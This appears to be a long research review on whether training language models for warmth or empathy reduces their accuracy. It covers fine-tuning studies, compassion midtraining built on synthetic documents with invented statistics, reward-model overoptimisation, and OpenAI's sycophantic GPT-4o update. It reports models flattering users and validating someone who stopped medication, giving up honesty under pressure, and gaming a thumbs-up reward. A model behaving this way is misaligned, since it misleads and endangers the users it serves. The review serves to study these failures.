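Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the examples. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained "cold" versions of Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and 79% of these differences were statistically significant.

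According to the preprint, the researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any fact that GPT-4o lost while making a reply warmer would therefore be missing from both versions, which makes the comparison fairer. Among the trained models, the comparison is weakest for GPT-4o, because its cold training was unstable and needed a lower learning rate, which may have changed the model less.

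Cold replies are not a neutral baseline, though. The instructions for writing them asked for information delivered "efficiently and clearly", and learning to do that might itself improve accuracy. On plain questions, cold training raised Llama-70B's accuracy from 78.3% to 85.4%. If training on these conversations lowered any model's accuracy by 5 points and a direct style raised it by 5, the cold model would look unharmed, and readers would wrongly attribute the warm model's drop to warmth.

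### The same conversations with no change of tone

Shi and colleagues tested this possibility by including a version with the original replies. They rebuilt the dataset from the same source with 15,870 conversations, about ten times its previous size, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on neutral and warm versions of it. The table shows how much each model's scores changed after neutral training and after warm training, compared with its scores before either. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.01 is one percentage point. The exception is counselling, where GPT-4o scored replies for empathy from 1 to 5.

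| Test (neutral / warm) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −0.02 / −0.06 | −0.05 / −0.09 | −0.14 / −0.05 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −0.09 / −0.09 | −0.09 / −0.06 | −0.03 / −0.02 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −0.02 / −0.03 | −0.03 / −0.04 | −0.10 / −0.09 |
| Belief honesty (MASK) | −0.16 / −0.08 | +0.32 / +0.34 | −0.26 / −0.11 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | −0.14 / +0.02 | +0.01 / −0.03 | −0.27 / −0.23 |
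| Counselling | −0.22 / +0.81 | −0.91 / +0.05 | −0.36 / +0.94 |

Neutral training often lowered scores at least as much as warm training did. The warm and neutral models scored within half a point of each other on average across trivia, misconceptions and medicine, but the warm models scored about one point higher on counselling. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the loss comes from training the models on long conversations and then testing them mostly on single questions.

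One sample answer in the *Nature* study's preprint fits this explanation. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral-Small began by apologising for "the mix-up earlier". The tests used single messages, so there had been no earlier exchange. The model had apparently learned how people talk in the middle of a conversation.

The honesty figures are less reliable than the rest. The test measures whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure, for example by writing an article claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. It has only 125 items, so a difference of about 0.12 between two models could easily be chance. Untrained Llama scored 0.50 on the full set but 0.36 on 100 items used in a later experiment. If those 100 came from the same 125, even a perfect score on the other 25 would give an overall score of only 0.49, so the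 same model's results must vary between runs.

The mathematics result for Llama should also be read with caution, because the score depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. The untrained model scored 0.39 with a short prompt asking for direct answers and 0.65 with a long prompt asking for warmth. The drop of 0.14 after neutral training may therefore reflect a change in how the model answers as well as a loss of ability.

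### Whether the neutral control answers the cold one

The neutral control shows that comparing a warm model with its original can't separate warmth from the effects of fine-tuning. But it doesn't explain why the warm models in the *Nature* study did worse than cold ones trained on the same conversations. If the mismatch were the only problem, both should have lost the same amount of accuracy.

The amount of training also differed. If each conversation counts as one training example, Ibrahim's open models went through about 200 updates, while Shi's went through about 500, with twice as many examples per update and twice the learning rate. Llama-3.1-8B is the only model that appears in both studies. Warmth training lowered its score on plain questions by 0.3 points in Ibrahim's study and by an average of 6.5 points in Shi's. Both studies drew questions from the same four sources but scored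 them differently. Shi's heavier training may explain the larger drop.

Another difference is that Shi's neutral replies were the originals, while a language model had rewritten the warm ones. If the rewriting also made them clearer, that could have hidden a loss of accuracy caused by warmth. The cold control avoids this problem because a model rewrote both versions, but its tone isn't neutral. Neither study included replies that a model had rewritten without changing their tone.

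The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for medicine and misconceptions, whereas Ibrahim's models answered in their own words. Warmth hardly affected the multiple-choice knowledge test in the *Nature* study, so Shi's format may miss the problem. A model choosing from fixed answers has less opportunity to soften a correction into agreement.

Shi and colleagues also didn't test their neutral models with sad users who state false facts, the situation in which Ibrahim's models did worst. In their sycophancy test, the user gives a view on philosophy, politics or language research, and the model then gives its opinion. Untrained Llama already sided with the user 96% of the time, which left little room for warmth to make it worse.

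Experiments with prompts show that warmth can reduce accuracy by itself, but not in every model. Prompts change a model's tone without any training, so a mismatch in training data can't explain the losses. Shi and colleagues compared the warm prompt from the earlier study with a prompt asking for accurate, concise answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the warm prompt lowered the score for misconceptions from 0.74 to 0.58 and for medical questions from 0.55 to 0.43. With GPT-4o-mini, it lowered these scores by only 0.01 and 0.02. In the preprint, a warm prompt raised Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions by 4.4 points but lowered Qwen-32B's by 4.1.

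Some models used in this dispute may be unusually easy to influence. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compares 13 open models of up to 20 billion parameters, prompted to adopt agreeable or disagreeable personas. An agreeable persona made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B notably more sycophantic, but had much less effect on Granite 3.3 2B and GPT-OSS 20B. In some models it had no effect or reduced sycophancy.

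### Training data that matches the tests

If the mismatch is to blame, examples closer to the tests should do less harm. Shi and colleagues built a second dataset of 4,803 examples, mostly from the training portions of the tests or from similar material. When they trained the same three models on warm replies to these questions, much of the loss disappeared. Llama's mathematics score fell by only 0.01, and its score on misconceptions didn't change. DeepSeek's mathematics score, which had dropped by 0.23 after warm training on conversations, didn't change either.

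This supports their explanation, but the new dataset was also less than a third the size of the old one. With the same settings, training on it took about 150 updates instead of 500, so less training may account for some of the improvement. The researchers didn't train on a neutral version of these examples, so they can't isolate the effect of warmth here.

Warm training on matched data also lowered belief honesty in all three models, from 0.50 to 0.27 in Llama, from 0.31 to 0.22 in Qwen3 and from 0.68 to 0.55 in DeepSeek. The test is noisy, but the consistent drop suggests that matching the questions doesn't remove every harmful effect of warm training.

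### Factual questions from upset users

People who need consolation often need information too, so Shi and colleagues built EMOFACT to study the two together. They took 1,664 questions from ten of their tests and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each one, which produced 13,312 variants. They tested Llama and DeepSeek on these variants, with and without training on the matched data.

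On trivia, misconceptions, medicine and honesty, the warm models scored an average of 2.5 points below the models without warmth training when prompts expressed no emotion, and 3.5 points below when they did. The gap widened similarly in the *Nature* study, from 7.43 to 8.87 points across its three emotions. Shi's figures are averages over four emotions and only two models, so they don't test Ibrahim's result for sadness very well.

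Emotional prompts also affected untrained models. Llama's score for medical reasoning fell from 0.43 to 0.29, and to 0.17 when the emotional sentence came at the end. It sometimes responded to a medical question by directing the user to crisis support. Belief honesty rose in every model, and Shi and colleagues suggest that emotion makes models answer more carefully. A simpler possibility is that the model responds to the last thing the user said. Untrained Llama's honesty rose from 0.36 to 0.60 when the emotional sentence came last, but didn't improve when it came first. If a model comforts a desperate user instead of writing the requested article about a moon-landing hoax, it avoids lying without doing the task.

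The failure in medicine is serious for users. A frightened person who asks about a drug interaction needs the answer, and a crisis line can't replace it.

### Rewarding empathy directly

Only one experiment in the dispute used reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues repeated PERM's method for rewarding empathy on the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, but with a different judge, GLM-4-9B. The table compares the model before training and after 500 steps.

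| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1–5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| Belief honesty | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Factual recall (TriviaQA) | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Mathematics | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Misconceptions | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 0.61 | 0.63 |

In a single training run on one model, empathy rose modestly and scores fell slightly on some tests of facts and honesty. The drop in honesty was seven or eight items out of 125, which could easily be chance. The drop in factual recall was statistically borderline on 500 questions, and that test requires an exact match, so it can mark a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently.

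Even if the losses are real, the experiment can't show whether rewarding empathy caused them, because it had no control in which the same policy was trained for a similar time on an unrelated reward. PERM's reward includes a bystander's judgement of accuracy, but the judge has no reference answer. The judge also scores replies to emotional messages, most of which contain no factual question, so the policy gets little training in being accurate while being kind.

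### Matching the tone to the task

Shi and colleagues propose that a model should learn when to be warm. They trained a second version of each model on the matched dataset, varying the tone of the replies by the source of the question. Replies were direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm where the user might want the model to agree with an error, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. The table compares this adaptive training with uniform warmth, as changes from the untrained model.

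| Test (warm / adaptive) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief honesty | −0.23 / −0.08 | −0.09 / +0.20 | −0.13 / −0.06 |
| Not siding with the user's opinion | 0.00 / +0.06 | 0.00 / +0.02 | +0.01 / +0.01 |
| Misconceptions | 0.00 / −0.03 | −0.02 / −0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 0.00 / −0.04 | +0.02 / −0.02 | −0.02 / −0.04 |
| Programming | +0.07 / −0.11 | −0.02 / −0.03 | −0.02 / +0.01 |
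| Safe replies | +0.06 / +0.08 | −0.04 / −0.08 | −0.01 / −0.03 |
| Counselling (1–5) | +0.14 / +0.10 | −0.39 / −0.26 | +0.09 / +0.03 |

Adaptive training did better than uniform warmth on honesty in all three models, but it did no better on misconceptions and worse on medicine. It reduced sycophancy most in Llama, which still sided with the user about 90% of the time. The researchers also scored each model's empathy with the four evaluators they had trained and with two LLM judges. Uniform warmth got the highest score in 17 of 18 comparisons with adaptive training and the untrained model, so adaptive training often lost some of the empathy it was meant to preserve.

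Part of the problem may be that the researchers set one tone for each source of questions. A medical question always got a professional answer, whether a student was revising for an exam or a mother was asking about her child's scan results. The mother needs the same facts, but also some recognition of why she is asking. Shi and colleagues suggest choosing the tone for each message and allowing a mixture. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Neither group has tested its suggestion.

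Asking for accuracy in a prompt is simpler but can make a model too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely failed to validate feelings that deserved it. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model, but across all 500 conversations it significantly increased failures to validate feelings in seven of the eight. In a smaller test with four models, a version of the prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two.

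This makes it less likely that the trade-off is only a weakness of small or old models, although *FIGS* tests instructions rather than training. Developers who penalise agreement in a reward model could cause the same problem. A man who says he feels guilty for missing his brother's last call may be wrong to think he could have saved him, and a reply can correct that belief without treating the guilt as a factual error.

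### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would train models on four versions of the same conversations, one with the original replies and three rewritten by a single language model in a warm, a neutral and a cold tone. Neither study included the neutral rewrite. If warmth causes the errors, models trained on the warm rewrite should do worse than those trained on the neutral one. If the mismatch between the conversations and the tests causes them, models trained on all four versions should do about equally badly, and replacing the conversations with material closer to the tests should help them all.

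Researchers would need to repeat this with both light and heavy training, since the two studies used different amounts, and keep the amount of training the same when they change the training material. They should include some models from each study and some newer ones. Each model should answer the same questions both freely and by multiple choice, with prompts that vary whether the user is sad and whether the user holds a false belief. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 23%, researchers would need about 2,900 answers per version, or fewer if every model answers the same questions. Several training runs per version would show how much the results vary by chance.

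The answer might still not apply to reinforcement learning, which rewards the policy's own replies instead of training it to imitate someone else's. A parallel experiment could train three policies on the same prompts, each with a different reward: one for empathy, one for clarity, and one for empathy with a penalty for factual errors. The prompts should include questions from upset people who are wrong about something checkable, such as whether antibiotics will cure their child's flu. Researchers could compare the three policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model. If the empathy policy made more errors than the clarity policy, and the penalty removed the difference without lowering human ratings of empathy, developers would know that rewarding empathy had reduced accuracy and that they could prevent this.

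## Experiments on how compassion and reward models change over training

The experiments described so far tested models immediately after the training under study, but developers usually train them further. Later training can weaken the compassion instilled earlier, an effect that two studies measured for compassion toward animals. A reward model can also lose accuracy as the policy changes, which two other studies measured on summaries and general instructions.

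### Compassion from synthetic documents

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more compassionate towards animals by training it on about 3,000 synthetic documents. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, write policy memos, research abstracts, news articles and similar texts in which concern for animals led to better results. The documents repeated this association and gave no direct moral instruction. The template for them cited supposed Berkeley research showing that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. It also asked for realistic statistics, which Gemini made up. Documents that linked compassion to AI assistants in this way worked better than documents about animal welfare alone. However, a developer who also wants an honest model may hesitate to teach it a value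 through false reports.

The researchers also trained another copy of the model on a similar number of questions about animals with compassionate answers. These were much shorter than the documents, totaling 0.19 million tokens compared with 5.12 million, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format. Many of the questions were also leading, such as one about whether yaks on organic farms suffer "brutal and inhumane treatment". When the researchers reworded the questions neutrally, the document-trained model still did 7 points better.

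They tested both models on ANIMA (Animal Norms In Moral Assessment), a set of 26 questions they developed alongside the training. In one, a city wants to relocate a colony of foxes from a park. In another, a farmer asks about spraying 1,200 acres of corn against aphids and doesn't mention the effect on other wildlife. An LLM judge passes or fails each reply on whichever of 13 dimensions apply, such as considering the animals' interests, suggesting less harmful alternatives and admitting uncertainty. Three dimensions apply to the farmer's question, so a reply that passes two scores 67%.

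The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh haven't yet compared its marks with human ones. In a side experiment, a model trained on Gemini's documents scored 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for one trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for one trained on Grok 4 Fast's. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini's broad training makes it better at writing about values, but the judge may have given higher marks to the first model because it had learned to write like Gemini.

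### What 5,000 unrelated examples left

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and answers with little about animals. The table gives ANIMA scores from this experiment and from a separate one, in which a control model had learned from documents about urban density instead of animals.

| First stage of training | Before Alpaca | After 2,500 examples | After 5,000 examples |
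|---|---|---|---|
| Animal documents | 76.8% | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| Animal questions and answers | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Animal documents (separate experiment) | – | – | 55.7% |
| Urban-density documents (separate experiment) | – | – | 44.8% |

The two experiments seem to disagree about whether the effect lasted because they used different comparisons. The first compared two ways of teaching compassion, and after training on 5,000 unrelated examples, documents no longer had an advantage over questions and answers. The second compared compassion training with training on something else, and after the same number of unrelated examples, a model trained on animal documents still scored 11 points higher than one that had learned nothing about animals. Most likely, some compassion survived but the format of the original training no longer mattered. However, the document-trained model scored 52.2%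 in one experiment and 55.7% in the other after nearly the same treatment, so differences of three or four points between experiments may mean little.

The scores don't support Brazilek and Tidmarsh's (2026) claim, in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, that values learned from documents are "substantially more durable" than those learned from instruction-tuning. Over the 5,000 examples, the document-trained model lost about 25 points, while the other model gained 11. The document-trained model kept a lead for a while only because it started much higher.

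Unrelated training probably raised ANIMA scores because ANIMA also measures how well a model answers questions. Llama scored 10.2% before any assistant training. Training it on general examples with little or nothing about animals raised this to 17.2% with one dataset and 20.4% with another. A model's score can therefore rise even as the model becomes less compassionate, if it gets better at answering questions. A score could also fall because replies got shorter, since a longer reply has room for more of the considerations that ANIMA counts.

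The model trained on the animal documents also did better than the urban-density model on a small test of compassion towards people, although the documents never mentioned people. That test included questions about whether an AI should seek power or defer to users, and the animal model deferred less. On ANIMA, the animal model did significantly worse than the urban-density model at recommending practical ways to reduce harm. Compassion includes a disposition to relieve suffering as well as concern about it, so a higher average score on ANIMA doesn't by itself show that a model is more compassionate.

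### Helpfulness data and code

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether the subject of later training affects how much compassion survives. They started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had learned from 3,000 animal documents, and fine-tuned copies on 5,000 examples from either Dolly, a collection of general questions and instructions, or Magicoder, which contains programming tasks. They also trained two copies with GRPO, one on 1,500 general prompts from a different collection and the other on 1,500 programming prompts.

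One test was an expanded version of ANIMA with 114 questions, 30 of them in English. The other was MORU (Moral Reasoning under Uncertainty), a set of 201 scenarios in English, Malay and Hindi about people, unfamiliar life forms and AI systems.

| Test | Midtrained only | Helpfulness SFT | Code SFT | Helpfulness GRPO | Code GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMA, English | 60.2% | 35.7% | 65.2% | 15.4% | 30.3% |
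| ANIMA, other languages | 38.6% | 22.9% | 48.6% | – | – |
| MORU, English-only run | 58.0% | 46.4% | 71.9% | – | – |
| MORU, all three languages | – | 52.3% | 51.2% | 28.0% | 25.9% |

One ANIMA question comes from a farmer in the Australian high country who is considering culling several hundred wild horses. The model fine-tuned on helpfulness data recommended culling and fencing, gave a budget, and scored 0%. The model fine-tuned on code scored 100%. It also described culling as perhaps the most effective option, but it raised the difficulty of killing the horses humanely and suggested fertility control and adoption.

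Higher ANIMA scores aren't always better. When a delicatessen owner asked for three sandwich recipes, the code model provided them, two with meat, and scored 0% because it didn't mention animal welfare. Seawell and colleagues use this reply to show that the model doesn't lecture people. That is a reasonable defence of the model, but the score suggests that ANIMA rewards some lecturing.

### Whether helpfulness training is the cause

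Seawell and colleagues conclude that helpfulness training erodes compassion and code training preserves it. The SFT results fit this conclusion, at least on ANIMA. Helpfulness training lowered the score on 24 of the 30 English questions and raised it on one. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two fine-tuned models runs from 19 to 40 points, so the small number of questions can't explain the whole difference. With so few questions, though, the effect of code training is uncertain. The results are consistent with anything from a 5-point loss to a 15-point gain relative to the midtrained model.

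However, the helpfulness data seem to have damaged the model more generally. Two of 20 sampled replies were garbled, compared with none from the midtrained or code-trained model. When a user asked how to treat a distressed colleague, the helpfulness model wrote about "reducing your overjustification-rationalized-overconcern". Seawell and colleagues describe this reply as coherent, but it shows that the model lost more than compassion. The score on ANIMA's control questions, which test whether a model reserves moral concern for things that could plausibly feel, also fell from 56% to 22%. A loss of compassion wouldn't explain that drop, since a less compassionate model should be more likely to dismiss things that can't suffer.

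The GRPO results are harder to reconcile with the conclusion. Code GRPO cut the ANIMA score in half, to 30.3%, which is lower than the score after helpfulness SFT. Code training therefore didn't preserve compassion under reinforcement learning. The helpfulness GRPO run used a small, older reward model from the OpenAssistant project, while the code run used the much larger Skywork-Reward-V2, so either the prompts or the reward models could have caused the gap between the two runs. In the earlier study by Brazilek and Tidmarsh, SFT reduced compassion but GRPO with the same OpenAssistant reward model didn't, so rewarding helpfulness doesn't always reduce compassion.

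The paper is also inconsistent about which questions the GRPO models answered. According to the main table, they answered all 114, but according to the text, a figure and an appendix, they answered only the 30 in English. The midtrained model scored 60% on the English questions but only about 44% on the full set. If the GRPO figures came from the full set, code GRPO would have lowered the model's score by about 14 points instead of 30. The English set is probably correct, because the researchers explain in the appendix which extra questions they excluded.

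The MORU results are less reliable. In the English-only run, the code model beat the helpfulness model by 25.5 points. In the English part of the three-language run, it led by 2.8 points, which could easily be chance. Seawell and colleagues attribute the lack of an overall gap in the three-language run to the code model's poor results in Hindi, but this can't explain why its lead in English almost disappeared. On ANIMA, the gap in English was about 30 points in both runs.

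Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged all the replies, so any bias it has towards a certain style or length would affect every comparison. All three researchers belong to Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a small organisation that promotes compassion in AI. The organisation helped develop the benchmarks, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh ended their summary of the first study with an appeal for funding. Evidence that ordinary training erodes compassion strengthens the case for the organisation's work. The researchers have published models, data and corrections to their own earlier figures, so another group could check the results fairly easily.

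Such a check should pair both sets of GRPO prompts with both reward models. It should also include better helpfulness data and a third subject, such as mathematics, to show whether training on helpfulness is unusually harmful to compassion or training on code is unusually harmless. Finally, it should include versions of Llama that were not trained on the animal documents. If these also scored about 30 points higher after training on code than after training on Dolly, the gap would reflect how the two datasets teach a model to answer questions rather than how much compassion survives.

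### How a small penalty can remove a trait

The exponential formula for the best policy suggests how a reward could remove compassion even if no rater objects to compassion. Suppose a midtrained model mentions the horses' suffering in 60% of its replies to farmers, and raters find this slightly off-topic, so the reward model scores those replies 0.3 points lower. With β at 0.1, the value in Seawell's GRPO runs, the best policy would mention the suffering in only 7% of replies.

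Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on thousands of replies that never mention animals makes a model less likely to bring them up itself, without even a mild dislike of the topic.

The compassion may still be there in some form. Seawell and colleagues cite a theory that fine-tuning mainly changes which kind of task a model infers from a prompt, suppressing earlier learning without erasing it. Researchers could test this by retraining the model on a few dozen animal documents. If the score recovered much faster than it rises in a model that had never seen such documents, suppression would be the better explanation.

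### When the policy moves away from its reward model

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a reward model can become less accurate as the policy changes, even if it was trained on unlimited comparisons of the starting model's replies. A reward model usually can't represent people's preferences exactly, so it learns the best approximation for the replies in its training data. A different approximation would be best for the replies the policy writes later.

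Suppose a reward model can learn only a single weight for expressions of sympathy. The starting model is curt, so raters nearly always prefer its more sympathetic replies, and the reward model learns a positive weight. After some training, the policy expresses sympathy in every sentence. Raters would now prefer less, but the reward model still gives higher scores for more. Collecting more comparisons of curt replies would not fix this, because the weight that fits them is still positive.

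The researchers demonstrated the problem by training a policy to choose points on a plane. The true reward had many peaks, and the reward model was a network too small to reproduce them all. The reward model ranked points accurately near the policy's starting position, but its accuracy soon fell as the policy moved. The true reward of the points the policy chose rose at first and then declined.

Their remedy reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to those the current policy has become more likely to produce. If the policy has become four times as likely to write one reply in a pair and twice as likely to write the other, that comparison should count eight times as much. With full-length replies, the weights can become so extreme that a few comparisons dominate. The researchers therefore raised each weight to the power of 0.001, so even a pair that had become a million times as likely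 would count only about 1.4% more.

The experiments tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large reward model in place of human judges. The trained model's summaries beat reference summaries 62.9% of the time with ordinary PPO and 73.6% with the new method. But the new method also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the most recent policy instead of the original model. In a separate single-run comparison, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and adding the reweighted reward model raised it to 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from the penalty, which is unsurprising because the reweighting used nearly equal weights.

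*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also treats the problem as one of adaptation, and reports that training went faster when the reward model kept adjusting to the policy's current replies. Neither approach can supply judgements that raters never made. For example, if the starting model never told a grieving user that he was the best son anyone could have, the old comparisons contain little evidence of what raters think of such a reply.

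### Four rounds of fresh comparisons

According to Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Bai and colleagues introduced weekly retraining in 2022 because their reward models had seen too few high-scoring replies. They restarted the policy from the SFT model each time.

Wolf and colleagues measured the effect of such updates over four rounds. In each round, the current policy answered each of 1,000 instructions twice, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters, used in place of human raters, chose the better answer to each. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on these choices and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times.

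The small reward model's scores moved closer to the large one's with each round, and the policies improved, though most of the gains came in the first three rounds. In the first round, the large model's score collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point (a KL divergence of about 200). In the fourth round, that score stayed positive even at high divergences. Some overoptimisation remained in every version.

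Fresh data and more data both contributed to this. One version discarded the old comparisons each round, so its reward model always had 1,000. It still did much better in the fourth round than in the first, so fresh comparisons helped even when the amount stayed the same. Keeping all the comparisons, 4,000 by the end, worked best. Mixing old and new comparisons while holding the total at 1,000 was only slightly better than using the new ones alone.

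Combining the reward models from different rounds was less useful. With the smallest reward models, averaging their scores did about as well as using the latest one. With somewhat larger ones, averaging or taking the lowest score did almost as well as keeping all the data.

### What retraining can entrench

Fresh comparisons fix the reward model but not necessarily the policy. When Wolf and colleagues carried the policy forward from round to round, it often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. In one version, its average score from the large model stayed at or below zero throughout the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the SFT model each round was the most reliable method. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the latest policy led to steady improvement, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

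The difficulty arose partly because the policy's replies had become less varied. This would matter for compassion because raters can only choose between the replies they see. If both replies to a bereaved user open with the same stock phrase, the comparison doesn't show whether the phrase is good. A reward model retrained on such comparisons gets no signal to lower the phrase's score, and the policy gets no signal to try anything else. Developers could avoid this by including some replies from older policies, other models or people in the comparisons.

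Ackermann and colleagues also continued training from the latest policy, but their policies kept improving, possibly because they hadn't deteriorated as badly before the reward model changed. Wolf's first reward models had fewer than 200 million parameters and were trained on only 1,000 comparisons, so overoptimisation began early.

Continuing from the latest policy can also weaken a quality learned in midtraining. A KL penalty that measures distance from the midtrained model pulls the policy back towards that model's compassion, but this pull weakens if developers move the reference point to the latest policy after each round. In the wild horses example, the share of replies that mention suffering stays at 7% however many rounds follow if the reference point is fixed. If the reference point moves, the share falls to 0.4% after the second round and 0.02% after the third.

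Retraining can also reinforce the raters' mistakes. If they prefer replies that take the user's side, they will favour the policy's latest, more skilful flattery in each new batch of comparisons. Wolf's experiment couldn't detect this because, like Gao's, it used a large reward model as the standard.

None of these four studies retrained a reward model for compassion, so it is unclear whether such a model would lose accuracy faster or slower than a general one. It might lose accuracy faster, because a policy can easily add more stock phrases of sympathy.

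Developers could measure this directly by having people judge 500 pairs of the current policy's replies in each round and checking how often the reward model agrees. This would give the rate to within about four percentage points. They should also include some pairs from the first round. If people's choices on those old pairs have changed, the raters' standards have changed, and lower agreement on the new pairs may be due to that rather than to the reward model.

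## Reports from deployed chatbots

OpenAI, Meta and Chai Research, which runs a companion app, have published accounts of training models on the reactions of real users. Williams and colleagues, by contrast, had to simulate the users whose ratings led their models to give harmful advice. The companies' accounts cover far more conversations than a laboratory could collect, but each company decides what to include.

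### A more agreeable ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive and effective. The updated model flattered people instead. A few days later, OpenAI added in a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

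Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied, in part, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." The reply was warm, but a compassionate one would have tried to get the person help. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*.

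OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company decides how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and introduced newer data, among other changes. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

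A new reward can have this effect even if the main reward doesn't change. Suppose a user writes that he has stopped taking his medication and feels wonderful, and the model has two possible replies. The numbers are invented.

| Reply | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Main + 0.6 × thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urges him to call his doctor | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.98 |
| Congratulates him | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.04 |

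The main reward scores the careful reply 0.3 points higher. If the starting model gives each reply half the time and β is 0.1, the best policy under this reward alone congratulates him 5% of the time. Adding the thumbs reward raises this to 65%. The congratulatory reply has the higher total reward once the weight on the thumbs reward exceeds 0.5.

Changes that look harmless separately can cause a failure when combined, as OpenAI suspects happened. In the example, the careful reply still leads by 0.06 points when the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.4. Another change to the training that added 0.1 points to the congratulations would, on its own, leave the careful reply ahead by 0.2. With both changes, the congratulations score 0.04 points higher than the careful reply, but a developer who tested each change separately would have approved both.

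### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI's offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. None of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, rather than risks to users such as a man who has stopped taking his medication.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use with those of users who had the old one. The trial users seemed to like the update. But OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so high ratings in the trial were poor evidence that it had improved in any other way. The empathy experiments had a similar weakness when related LLM judges both trained and graded a policy.

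OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. The company chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some were more concerned about tone and style. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the company overruled the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone because A/B tests showed that users kept coming back (excerpted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*). According to The Decoder's summary of the Times report, that team had specifically found the new version too sycophantic. A test for sycophancy might have prevented the release if OpenAI's account is right, but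 if the Times is right, the company already had the information such a test would have given it and put more weight on how often users returned.

### The rollback

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

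Some of the flattery may have come from the system prompt rather than the new reward. According to Georgetown Law, an OpenAI model designer wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It said problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. By late July 2025, however, the company had published only general descriptions of its fixes, and Georgetown Law found no independent verification of them.

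OpenAI also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help reduce advice that people like at first but later regret. But if the company measured satisfaction by whether people return, it could reward sycophancy again, since the Times reports that users in its tests were more likely to return to the sycophantic version. Carroll and colleagues' lonely man also returns to the chatbot that has made him dependent, and he rates it highly.

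Some users became strongly attached to GPT-4o. In January 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose the model every day, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Fortune (2026) put the number of these users at about 100,000 and reported that they were protesting, partly because they found the model's successor cold. Their protests show that a developer may find it hard to withdraw a personality once some people rely on it. They were using a version without the April update, so their attachment isn't evidence that people wanted the flattery back.

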